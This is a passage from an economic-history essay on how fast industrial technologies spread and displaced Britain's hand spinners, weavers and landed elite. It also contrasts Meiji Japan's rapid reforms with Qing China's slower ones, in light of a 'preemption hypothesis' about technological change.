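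The efficiency of American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 broad groups of industries, which is good evidence for a common cause. According to Devine's figures, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in ten years. Lighter buildings and a faster flow of materials would have raised output per unit of capital, but a change of power source alone would not have. Factories were also already about halfway through the switch to electricity when the surge began.

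The labour market was another common cause. Before 1914 more than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States. The war and then new immigration laws stopped most of this, and by the 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Henry Ford's assembly line was spreading in the same years, helped by Ford's willingness to publicise it. David and Wright therefore credit the surge to the combination of a new factory system and a new labour market. If cheap labour had kept arriving, electric motors might well have taken longer to raise productivity, so the length of the 40-year lag depended partly on American politics.

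### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can understate a firm's productivity while it is redesigning a factory. For example, a firm might have 100 workers who make 100 units a year. If ten of them spend a year planning a new layout, the firm makes only 90 units and its measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. But the firm has also produced the new layout, which is valuable even though statisticians usually don't count it as investment. The next year the ten return to production, and the 100 workers make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22 per cent, although it is only 10 per cent above where it started, and part of that 10 per cent is a return on the year of planning.

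*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) named the effect after the shape of this path on a graph, a dip followed by a steep rise. The hidden investment can include new processes, products, business models and training. Official figures understate productivity growth while firms build these assets and overstate it once the assets begin to produce returns.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment that went with research, software and computer hardware. Including it put their estimate of American productivity 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official statistics missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year over that period, which is comparable to the contribution of steam at its peak. The estimates are uncertain because they infer much of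 the hidden investment from the stock-market value of firms, and investors may also value a firm highly because it has little competition.

The J-curve fits electricity reasonably well, since manufacturers spent years on new layouts and methods before they saw the full benefit. It explains much less of the delay with steam, because Britain had so few engines before 1830 that even a large error in measuring each one's benefits would hardly have changed measured national productivity.

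### The logistic curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches showed that the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed followed an S-shaped path, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it neared a ceiling. Economists usually describe such a path with the logistic curve:

f(t) = F / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here f is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t, F is the ceiling on that share, m is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling, and b is the growth constant. While users are rare, their number grows at a rate of roughly b a year. Use reaches 10 per cent of the ceiling when b(t − m) = −ln 9 and 90 per cent when b(t − m) = ln 9, so the time between them is 2 ln 9 / b, or about 4.4/b. With b = 0.1, use takes 24 years to rise from 1 to 10 per cent of the ceiling and another 44 to reach 90 per cent. With b = 0.5, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent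 takes less than nine years.

The American factory figures fit this curve fairly well. If the ceiling was 100 per cent, the rise from about 5 per cent in 1899 to 50 per cent in 1919 implies a b of 0.15, and the further rise to 78 per cent in 1929 implies 0.13. At those rates, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 30 to 35 years.

An S-curve can arise because people learn about a technology from those who already use it, or because the technology becomes worth buying at different times for different users, as in the earlier worked example. In either case, the curve is of little use for early forecasts. When only a few per cent of people use a technology, the data can give a fair estimate of b but almost no information about F, because a technology that will stop at 20 per cent looks nearly the same at that stage as one that will reach everybody.

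On the curve, a factory with one electric motor also counts the same as a factory with a thousand. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that technologies generally do not follow a logistic path when the measure includes how much each adopter uses them.

### Adoption lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries and estimated an average adoption lag of 45 years. They inferred the lag from the curve of each technology's use in each country, since few records show when somebody first used a machine. In their model, use grows fast just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a curve that is still flattening quickly indicates a recent arrival. For example, they dated the arrival of steam and motor ships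 in the United States to 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent.

In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention. They could make plausible and precise estimates for only 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs that had enough data. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter on average.

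Part of that trend could be an artifact of the data, which ended in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 could not have shown a lag much longer than 20 years, and countries that had not yet adopted it were left out. But lags fell almost as steeply among technologies invented before 1950, which the cut-off affects much less, so the acceleration is probably real, though this is less certain for the newest inventions.

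Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They separated the date a technology arrived from its intensity of use, meaning how much of it a country uses relative to the size of its economy. The table's last column compares the typical country with the Western average.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years | Intensity of use |
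|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The average adoption lag was 42 years, and lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used technologies widened. Poor countries typically got newer technologies sooner than they had got older ones, but used them less relative to rich countries. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two patterns together can account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western countries and the rest since 1820. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low use in the twentieth.

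*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a more recent study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, added mobile networks and green technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Fourth-generation mobile networks took only two years, but recent inventions can still have long lags. Solar power took 56 years from the first silicon cell in 1954, and much of that time passed before panels were cheap enough to compete. Electric cars took 37 years from a General Motors prototype in 1973.

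Fink and colleagues found that developing countries use fourth-generation mobile networks more intensively than rich ones, but the underlying data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

The main problem with applying these averages to the preemption hypothesis is that they describe how technologies spread between countries. We can learn little about hand spinners in Lancashire from the average lag of 130 years for spindles, because inventors built the machines there and employers bought them within a few years.

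### Productivity and social change

National productivity is an average across all trades, but a new machine often takes work from only one. Suppose 2 per cent of a country's workers do a certain job, and over ten years a machine allows half as many to do the same work. If those who leave find equally productive work, national output per worker rises by about 1 per cent, or 0.1 percentage points a year, which is hard to detect when harvests vary from year to year. Yet one worker in a hundred has had to find a new trade, and in a town that depended on the old one, it could be one in three.

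The mismatch was even greater in Britain, because the machines that first displaced hand spinners, the jenny and Arkwright's frame, did not run on steam. The 80-year lag that Crafts found is how long steam took to raise national growth, so it cannot be used to estimate how long hand spinners had to adjust.

Productivity figures also miss much of how people's lives changed. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) point out in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* that British towns grew at unprecedented rates during these decades of slow economic growth. They cite research attributing about a third of the extra deaths in nineteenth-century British towns to coal use. A family that moved from a village to Manchester and lost a child there had felt the effects of industrialization, regardless of how fast output per worker was growing.

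Productivity can also rise quickly without much change in who owns industry, as it did in the United States in the 1920s. American manufacturing output rose by 64 per cent between 1919 and 1929 while total hours of work fell by 5 per cent, a much sharper change in productivity than any in Britain a century earlier. Electricity let factory owners produce more with the workers they had, and it did not bring in a rival group to replace the owners.

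Still, slow productivity growth limits how much work machines could have taken over. If they had taken over a quarter of all British work between 1780 and 1830, and the displaced workers had found equally productive jobs, output per worker would have risen by a third. That would have added almost 0.6 percentage points a year, more than the whole growth rate of about 0.4 per cent. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021) describes later work in which Crafts found that the kinds of work people did changed but total employment did not collapse. He attributes the slow rise in wages to slow productivity growth, not mass unemployment.

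This is strong evidence against any version of the preemption hypothesis in which machines replaced most British workers within a generation of Watt. It doesn't rule out that machines quickly ruined particular trades, and it has little bearing on who owned the country's wealth or governed it. By 1850, when steam was only beginning its strongest two decades of growth, the Luddites had long since lost and Parliament had repealed the Corn Laws.

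## How fast Britain's old order lost its work, wealth and power

We have to date the losses of Britain's old order directly, because national averages cannot show when it fell. It lost work, wealth and power at very different speeds. In the table, the start is the first clear loss, the midpoint is roughly when half of the eventual loss had happened, and the end is when little remained.

| | Start | Midpoint | End |
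|---|---|---|---|
| Work: hand spinning | about 1770 | about 1800 | early 1830s |
| Work: handloom weaving of cotton | about 1820 | about 1839 | about 1860 |
| Wealth: land's share of the total | about 1770 | about 1850 | about 1910 |
| Power: landowners' control of government | 1832 | about 1885 | 1911 |

Some of these dates are judgments, especially the midpoints for spinning and for power.

### Hand spinning

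Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that Britain had about 700,000 hand spinners in 1770, or 8 per cent of its population. Nearly all were women, and the rest were children. Hand spinning was probably the largest employment outside farming. Women could fit it around other jobs, and in winter it was often the only paid work they could get.

Between 1760 and 1830, machines raised a spinner's output more than a hundredfold. They took over cotton first and then wool and flax, which were harder to mechanise.

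Nobody counted the unemployed, so Schneider compared descriptions of local work from three dates. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young reported spinning in more than half of the places he described, and women could find work almost everywhere. In 1797 the social investigator Frederick Eden found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, received replies from 1,563 parishes. Of these, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. Of the places Schneider matched between Young's books and the 1834 survey, more than 40 per cent had spinning in Young's time, but none reported it in 1834.

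Only about a tenth of parishes answered the commission, and the poorest may have been the most eager to reply. Humphries and Schneider add that grain farms were hiring fewer people, so machines did not cause all of the unemployment. The disappearance of hand spinning is much harder to explain without machines. The midpoint of its decline is less certain. Eden saw little shortage of work in 1797, but Humphries and Schneider put the job losses in the hundreds of thousands by the early nineteenth century. A date of about 1800 roughly fits both.

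Mills in the 1790s paid about twice what hand spinners had usually earned, but few of the women who lost work could take mill jobs. The early mills stood beside fast rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire, far from most spinners' homes, and had little work for the women's husbands. Many owners preferred to employ workhouse orphans. Even in 1851, factory spinning employed less than 1 per cent of the population, or at most about 200,000 people, and more than half of them were men and boys.

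The fall in spinners' pay is harder to measure. Allen (2016), in *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions*, reports a drop from 12 pence a day in 1770 to 5 pence in 1795. But the account books suggest that most spinners had earned only 3 or 4 pence. If so, few had ever earned 12 pence, and their main loss was the work rather than the drop in pay.

Low pay also explains how so many jobs could disappear while barely affecting the national accounts. If 700,000 spinners each earned 3.5 pence a day for 250 days a year, together they earned about £2.6 million, or around 2 per cent of national income. But a wife's earnings from spinning could decide whether a labourer's family needed parish relief. Humphries and Schneider argue that losing this work made women dependent on husbands whose wages were not yet high enough to support a family.

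The state did little. Parliament investigated distress among Lancashire spinners in 1780 and took no action. A booklet published that year proposed a tax on the machines, which Schneider thinks may be the first proposal to tax automation. Parishes spent more on relief, but that did not bring back the work.

### Handloom weaving

Cheap machine-made yarn at first created a lot of work for weavers, most of whom were men with looms in their cottages. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) describes the rise and fall of the cotton weavers.

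| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | 0% |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

The weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. Their weekly earnings rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830, according to figures in Crafts (2020), *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson find in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

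Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* attributes this collapse to the power loom, but the dates do not fit well. Power looms wove only a tenth of cotton cloth in 1820, and the number of hand weavers had grown by 30 per cent since 1806. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and the peace of 1815 sent thousands of soldiers home to look for work. Overcrowding probably caused most of the early fall in pay, and the power loom then kept it from recovering.

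Allen argues that the weavers' high pay during the boom also brought the power loom into use sooner. In 1802 William Horrocks patented a loom that averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. A standard piece of hand-woven cloth then cost 300 pence, and a power loom could compete at that price if it averaged 33 passes and the mill also had a new machine for preparing the thread. If weavers' pay relative to building labourers' had stayed at its pre-boom level, the same cloth would have cost 245 pence and the loom would have needed about 70 passes to compete. Engineers did not reach that speed until around 1820, so on these figures high pay brought the weavers' replacement forward by nearly two decades.

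The Irish linen industry supports Allen's argument. A cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen, and Ulster's employers knew it well, but labour was so cheap that they still used hand weavers in the 1840s. They began to switch in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had raised wages.

Machines could destroy a trade without putting most of its existing workers out of work. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) describes a study of English bootmaking that used census records from 1851 to 1911. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared, but few working bootmakers lost their jobs. The old trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

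The number of hand weavers in cotton fell by 74 per cent between 1832 and 1845, too fast for retirement alone to explain. If nobody had joined the trade and the existing weavers had retired evenly over a forty-year working life, the number would have fallen by about a third. Most of the rest of the fall must have come from weavers giving up the trade or dying. Weavers had asked for help for decades, but Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808, and a royal commission that reported in 1841 offered them little beyond advice to find other work.

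### The dispute over wages

Spinners and weavers suffered badly, but economic historians disagree about whether British workers as a whole gained or lost. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen argued that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew, and that the profit rate doubled. In a widely quoted version of his result, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who had described the misery of factory workers in the 1840s.

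Crafts recalculated the figures with newer estimates of national income and found that wages lagged behind output per worker by much less. Over the same sixty years, output per worker rose by 38 per cent and the purchasing power of wages by 21 per cent.

He also objected to the way Allen had estimated labour's share of national income. That share is

LS = (w/p) / (Y/L)

where w is the money wage, p the price of everything the country produces, Y real output and L the number of workers. Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought, because no good index of p existed. The difference matters when the two sets of prices diverge. If a mill's wages stay the same while the price of its cloth falls by 20 per cent, its workers cost 25 per cent more in terms of cloth. Workers who spend most of their pay on bread and rent hardly notice.

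| | Labour's share, *Engels' Pause* | Labour's share, Crafts | Land rents' share, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 1830 | 49.9% | 60.7% | 15.1% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 8.5% |

The two series agree in 1800 only because Crafts took Allen's figure as his starting point. After 1800 they give opposite results for workers, but both show a steep fall in land rents. On Crafts's figures, industrial profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners.

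Other wage series show larger gains. *Unreal wages?* (2019), by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, uses payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a labourer worked. Their series rises by 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840, enough to remove most of the pause. But people on yearly contracts were often servants who lived with their employers, and their pay may not have followed that of day labourers. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer this series.

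In December 2025, Robert Atkinson, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, rejected the idea of a long pause altogether. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* attributes the disappointing wages to war debts, bad harvests and slow productivity growth. These are reasonable explanations for slow wage growth, but they don't show that wages grew quickly. The two studies Atkinson cites for workers' gains cover the years after 1820, not the half-century before. He also argues that Engels's name should make readers suspicious of the idea, although Allen coined the phrase.

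Between 1770 and 1820 Britain's real wages rose by only 12 per cent, but its population was growing by 1.13 per cent a year, about three times as fast as before. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Without the new industries, the average worker would probably have been poorer.

The averages in these series rule out a general collapse in pay, but we can learn little from them about the spinners, whose irregular earnings hardly appear in the data. The Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* notes, quoting the historian E. P. Thompson, that some of the bitterest conflicts of the time were over matters that no wage series measures, such as working hours and child labour.

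### How long landowners stayed rich

In 1700, farmland made up more than half of Britain's national wealth, by Thomas Piketty's estimates in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). By the middle of the nineteenth century it made up between a quarter and a third, and by 1910 less than a tenth. Land rents also fell, from 21.8 per cent of national income in 1770 to 10.5 per cent in 1850.

Landowners collected more rent even though their share of national income fell by more than half. Crafts's growth rates imply that the economy was about four and a half times as large in 1860 as in 1770, so total rent rose by about three-quarters in real terms. Landowners received only about 5 per cent of the income the economy had added, but a landowner comparing his accounts with his grandfather's would have seen little cause for alarm.

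In *Men of Property* (1981), the historian W. D. Rubinstein tried to establish who Britain's richest people were, using the valuations that courts recorded when people died. These left out land, so he combined them with a national survey of landownership from the 1870s. He found that landowners made up more than half of the very rich until about 1880, a century after Arkwright opened his first mill. The richest non-landowners were more often London bankers and merchants than manufacturers.

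Rubinstein's result depends partly on who counts as a landowner, since a banker who bought an estate appears in the survey beside families who had held theirs for centuries. Rubinstein thought few new fortunes went into large estates, while the historian F. M. L. Thompson thought many did. If Thompson is right, some of the wealth that seems to show the old elite surviving was new money. But the survey also showed that fewer than 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and many of the largest estates belonged to old titled families.

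Many of those families also profited from industries they didn't run. They collected royalties from mines under their land and ground rents from towns that spread across it. The Grosvenors, later dukes of Westminster, became one of the richest families in the country because they owned farmland that turned into Mayfair and Belgravia.

The serious losses came after the mid-1870s. Railways had opened the American prairies, steamships carried the grain cheaply, and the price of wheat in Britain fell by more than half in twenty years. Rents then fell too, especially in the grain counties of the south and east. In 1894 the government introduced a new tax on inherited estates, and after the First World War many families sold land. People at the time believed that a quarter of England was sold between 1918 and 1921, though John Beckett and Michael Turner have since argued that the share was much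 lower.

### Why landed families did not build the mills

Landowners had more capital than anyone else in 1770, yet few of them became manufacturers. *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti, 2008) proposes that this was because parents shape their children's tastes to suit the lives they expect them to lead. A craftsman's son would earn almost nothing as an apprentice and much more as a master, so his parents had reason to teach him patience. A landowner's son would receive about the same rent all his life, so he had less use for patience, and his parents taught him to enjoy leisure.

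A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could matter. Let a person value his life at

U = c₁ + βc₂

where c₁ and c₂ are what he consumes when young and old, and β is his patience. Suppose that nobody can borrow and that parents can raise β from 0.5 to 0.7 at a cost of 1.4 units of effort. The craftsman's son will consume 1 and then 9, so more patience is worth 0.2 × 9, or 1.8, and his parents make the effort. The landowner's son will consume 5 and then 5. For him it is worth only 1.0, so his parents do not.

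Then somebody invents a spinning machine that returns 1.6 units later for each unit invested now. The craftsman's patient family values that return at 0.7 × 1.6, or 1.12, and invests. The landowner's family values it at 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8, and does not invest. The difference in patience had little effect on who was rich before the machine existed, but now the craftsman's family saves in each generation and eventually becomes richer than the landowner's.

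The model fits the origins of many manufacturers, who came from families of craftsmen, traders and prosperous farmers. It fits the landowners less well. The Duke of Bridgewater nearly ruined himself in the 1760s to build a canal from his coal mines to Manchester, and the Marquess of Stafford put £100,000 into the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. Both men were willing to wait years for a return, which they would not have been if they had no patience. Landowners seem to have invested readily in projects that raised the value of their land, and much less in mills.

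A simpler reason is that strict settlement tied many owners to their land until Parliament gave them a general power to sell it in 1882. An estate also brought influence over elections and a position in the county, which a cotton mill did not. A family could therefore accept a lower return on land without being any less patient than its neighbours.

### Parliament and the cabinet

Landowners gave up political power in stages, mostly by their own votes. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to about one adult man in five and took seats from small boroughs that great landowners had controlled. Earl Grey, the prime minister who passed it, was a landed aristocrat and defended it as a way to avoid revolution. The second Reform Act, in 1867, roughly doubled the electorate. The secret ballot of 1872 stopped landlords from checking how their tenants voted, and in 1884 Parliament extended the vote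 to most male householders in the countryside.

Machines contributed indirectly to the first of these reforms. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that constituencies near the Swing riots, in which labourers destroyed threshing machines, were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. This is good evidence that unrest helped the bill, but threshing machines were only one of the labourers' grievances, and the demand for reform was decades older than the riots.

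Landowners also still held a large majority in the House of Commons that repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. Many voted against repeal, but others followed the prime minister, Robert Peel, in supporting it. The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey has argued that some could do so because they had put money into railways, mines and urban property and depended less on the price of grain. Her evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that landed families had no interest in new investments.

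Repeal did landowners little harm for a generation, because foreign grain was still expensive to ship. When prices collapsed in the 1870s, Germany and France brought back duties on grain, but Britain did not. By then urban voters, who wanted cheap bread, outnumbered the landowners' supporters, and no government was willing to tax imported grain. When landowners gave up their protection in 1846, no one could know how much they would need it once steam transport made foreign grain cheaper to ship.

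Landowners kept hold of the government for much longer. According to W. L. Guttsman's *The British Political Elite* (1963), landed families supplied about two-thirds of cabinet members between 1830 and 1868, a little over half from 1868 to 1886, and about half from then until 1916. Their share dropped below a quarter only in the period from 1916 to 1935. The election of 1885 probably produced the first House of Commons in which landowners were a minority, but the Marquess of Salisbury still governed from the House of Lords until 1902.

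The final confrontation began in 1909, when the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The Liberal government fought two elections over the issue in 1910, and the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the old ones if necessary. Under that threat, the Lords passed the Parliament Act of 1911 by 131 votes to 114. They lost their veto over taxes and spending, and could only delay most other bills for about two years. The transfer of power had taken 79 years, from the first Reform Act in 1832 to the Parliament Act.

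### Measurement and aristocratic office

The economist Douglas Allen thinks the aristocracy lost its place in government for a different reason. In *The Institutional Revolution* (2011), he starts from the point that officials were hard to supervise before accurate clocks, standard measures, railways and steamships. If a fleet arrived late, the Admiralty could not easily tell whether the captain had been lazy or the wind had been against him. The Crown therefore needed servants who had a great deal to lose if they were caught.

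The logic reduces to a simple condition. An official who could gain g by cheating stays honest if

pH ≥ g

where p is the chance that his superiors detect him and H is what disgrace would cost him. If they catch one cheat in twenty, H must be at least twenty times g. Douglas Allen argues that aristocrats met this condition because they had sunk their fortunes into country houses, manners and connections that were worth little outside high society. Once better measurement let the state catch one cheat in two, H had to be only twice g, and the threat of losing a salary and a pension was enough. Professional officials could then replace aristocrats at lower cost.

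The theory helps explain some strange customs, such as the sale of army officers' commissions, which lasted until 1871. It could also explain why aristocrats avoided trade, since a man with a profitable factory had less to fear from disgrace at court. The early British excise also fits the theory. Its officers measured barrels of beer, supervisors could check their figures, and by the early eighteenth century it already employed salaried men who had passed an examination.

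Langlois (2013), in *The Institutional Approach to Economic History*, places the book among works that ask what problem a puzzling institution solved, rather than why some countries became rich. Critics call the results "just-so" stories because they fit the facts without excluding other explanations. Langlois defends the approach as long as scholars keep testing and revising the stories, but he thinks the best ones also explain how the institution changed.

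Douglas Allen's account is weakest here. China had chosen officials by examination for centuries without steamships or accurate clocks, so poor measurement cannot by itself have made aristocratic government necessary. Better measurement may explain why the British state stopped needing aristocratic officers and clerks. It explains much less about cabinet ministers, whose performance is still hard to measure, or about the Parliament Act, which the Lords accepted because they had lost two elections.

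### Owning the capital and the state

The AI researcher Beren Millidge cites the landed aristocracy as a warning to people who expect that humans could live comfortably on the returns from their capital even if AI did most of the work. Millidge argues that the aristocracy seemed to be in that position before the industrial revolution. It owned most of the capital and controlled the political system, and industry needed capital, yet within one or two hundred years it had become a minor force.

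He gives several reasons. The new economy's most valuable assets were factories and railways, which landowners did not already own and found hard to judge. Many industrial firms also grew by reinvesting their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Whenever newcomers capture part of the growth, the original owners' share shrinks, even if their wealth increases.

The falling share of land rents in British income fits that last point. Landowners did better than that falling share suggests, because they also had dividends, royalties and urban rents. By 1896 more than a quarter of peers were company directors. But these other sources of income did not preserve landowners' lead over everyone else.

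The claim about political power needs more qualification. Landowners used their control of the state to enclose fields, build canals and decide when to widen the franchise, and their families still filled about half the places in the cabinet more than a century after Watt's patent. Their decline was also very comfortable. The people who owned estates in 1770 died before their class lost its position, and so did most of their grandchildren.

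The record on wealth and power is strong evidence against preemption. The old elite had several generations to respond, and it bargained over most of the terms of the change. It came closest to being preempted when cheap transport of grain destroyed the value of much farmland, after voters had made new tariffs impossible.

The loss of work supports the hypothesis better than the loss of wealth or power. Spinning at home had employed one person in twelve, and it disappeared within about sixty years without any effective response. Hand weaving of cotton went from its peak to near extinction in forty years. But Parliament still had time to act. It heard from the spinners in 1780 and from the weavers repeatedly after 1800, and it chose to let the machines replace them. Hardly any of these workers could vote, so MPs had little to fear from them at an election.

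## Faster change under foreign threat and conquest

Britain's landowners gave up control of the government over 79 years. Japan's regional lords and its hereditary warriors, the samurai, lost their domains, stipends and swords within 23 years of an American squadron's first visit. The Aztec rulers lost their capital little more than two years after Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico. Foreigners had arrived with better weapons in both of these faster cases, but technology was only one of several causes, so the cases are weaker evidence for the preemption hypothesis than they appear. Japan also had hardly any of the machines that had changed Britain when the old Japanese order fell.

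### Japan from 1853 to 1877

In 1853 the Tokugawa shogun, Japan's military ruler, directly governed only about 15 per cent of the country. According to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018), some 260 lords governed most of the rest, with their own armies, taxes and laws. Samurai and their families, about 6 per cent of the population, lived mainly on hereditary stipends of rice.

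| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1853 | Commodore Matthew Perry sails into Edo Bay and demands that Japan open its ports |
| 1858 | The shogunate signs treaties that open ports and give up control of tariffs |
| 1862 | The shogunate begins to form Western-style army units |
| 1863–64 | Western warships bombard the domains of Satsuma and Choshu |
| 1868 | Satsuma, Choshu and their allies overthrow the shogun in the emperor's name |
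| 1869 | The lords surrender their registers of land and people to the emperor |
| 1871 | The new government replaces the domains with prefectures |
| 1873 | It introduces conscription and a national land tax |
| 1876 | It bans samurai from wearing swords and converts their stipends into bonds |
| 1877 | The conscript army defeats a samurai rebellion in Satsuma |

The lords gave up their domains with little resistance. Many owed heavily, and the new government took over their debts and gave them comfortable incomes. Most samurai did worse, since their bonds paid much less than the old stipends. Yet the men who abolished the samurai's privileges were samurai themselves, mainly from Satsuma and Choshu. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) describes how seven men from those two domains still steered national policy at the end of the 1880s. The class lost its legal position,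 but some middle-ranking samurai gained far more power than the old order would have allowed.

Peasants resisted too, rising in 1873–74 against the land tax, conscription and compulsory schooling. In several prefectures people believed that the government was drawing blood from its subjects and sending it along the new telegraph lines for foreigners to drink. The government crushed the revolts.

### Technology, threat and earlier conditions

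Imported weapons helped to decide who ruled Japan. The Choshu domain bought thousands of modern rifles in 1865 and beat the shogun's army the next year. Industrial machinery came later. Japan's first railway opened in 1872, a year after the government abolished the domains, and its first large and profitable steam-powered cotton mill opened in 1883. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) found that Japan's comparative advantage only shifted towards the industries that could gain most from Western technology after the government had made vast amounts of technical knowledge available in Japanese.

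Industrial technology first reached the samurai as foreign warships, and mills and railways had still not taken their work or wealth by 1876. Satsuma and Choshu had wanted to expel the foreigners until the warships shelled them. Their leaders then concluded that Japan needed a national army and a national tax to pay for it. But a foreign threat does not reliably produce reform. Korea and Vietnam also faced one and lost their independence.

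Literacy and established markets also helped Japan to reform. Haym and Motin put literacy at 35 per cent early in the Meiji period, which began in 1868. Nearly all samurai could read, so the government could quickly turn soldiers into officials. Merchants in Osaka had traded rice futures since the early eighteenth century. *Averting a Great Divergence*, by the historian Peer Vries, traces many of the foundations of the Meiji changes to the Tokugawa period. But Qing China had busy markets too, and the historian Evelyn Rawski estimated that 30 to 45 per cent of its men could read to some degree. Literacy and markets therefore help to explain how Japan could reform so fast, but they don't explain why China didn't.

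Taxation is a better candidate. In *Asia's Little Divergence*, Sng and Moriguchi argue that the ruler of a large country cannot watch his officials closely, so they can take too much from taxpayers and keep it. He has to keep taxes low and government small to limit the damage. Before 1850, Japan's many small governments taxed more heavily than China's government did and provided more public goods.

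### Qing China under similar pressure

China met Western warships more than a decade before Japan did, and began limited reforms at about the same time.

| | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| First major confrontation with a Western navy | 1853 | 1839–42 |
| First limited military reforms | 1862 | 1861 |
| Government commits itself to wide reform | 1868 | 1901 |
| Old elite loses its privileges | 1871–76 | 1905 |
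| Old regime falls | 1868 | 1912 |

In 1905 China's imperial court abolished the examinations through which the country's elite had gained office for centuries. Before then, officials had founded arsenals, shipyards, mines and foreign-language schools, but had mostly left the country's institutions alone. Conservatives denounced reformers as traitors. China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line near Shanghai, opened in 1876, and the authorities tore it up the following year amid local unrest. Only defeat by Japan in 1894–95 and a foreign invasion in 1900 persuaded the court to attempt reforms like Japan's.

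Koyama and colleagues think the difference in size explains much of this. In their model a country is a line, and a government's strength fades with distance from its base. If equal threats appear at both ends and the state has to protect everybody, the costs of defence under one government and under two are

K₁ = m + θ(T + bL/2)²

K₂ = 2m + 2θT²

where T is the strength of each threat, L the country's length, b the rate at which a government's strength fades, m the fixed cost of each government and θ the cost of building strength. A single government does best in the middle, and must be strong enough there to match the threat after its power has faded over half the country. Two governments can each sit at their own frontier. The table uses invented values of T = 10, b = 1, m = 50 and θ = 1.

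| | One threat | Two threats, short country (L = 4) | Two threats, long country (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with one government | 150 | 194 | 450 |
| Cost with two governments | 200 | 300 | 300 |

For centuries China's main enemies came from the northern steppe, so a single government based near that frontier was the most efficient arrangement. After 1839 China faced European navies in the south and east as well as Russia by land, and in 1874 its statesmen openly disagreed about which frontier to defend first. A small country under the same pressure gains by uniting, as Japan did. The Qing court let its provinces raise armies and taxes to fight the Taiping rebels of 1850–64, but it never trusted them. Its distrust had some basis, since the provincial assemblies it created in its late reforms helped bring it down in 1911–12.

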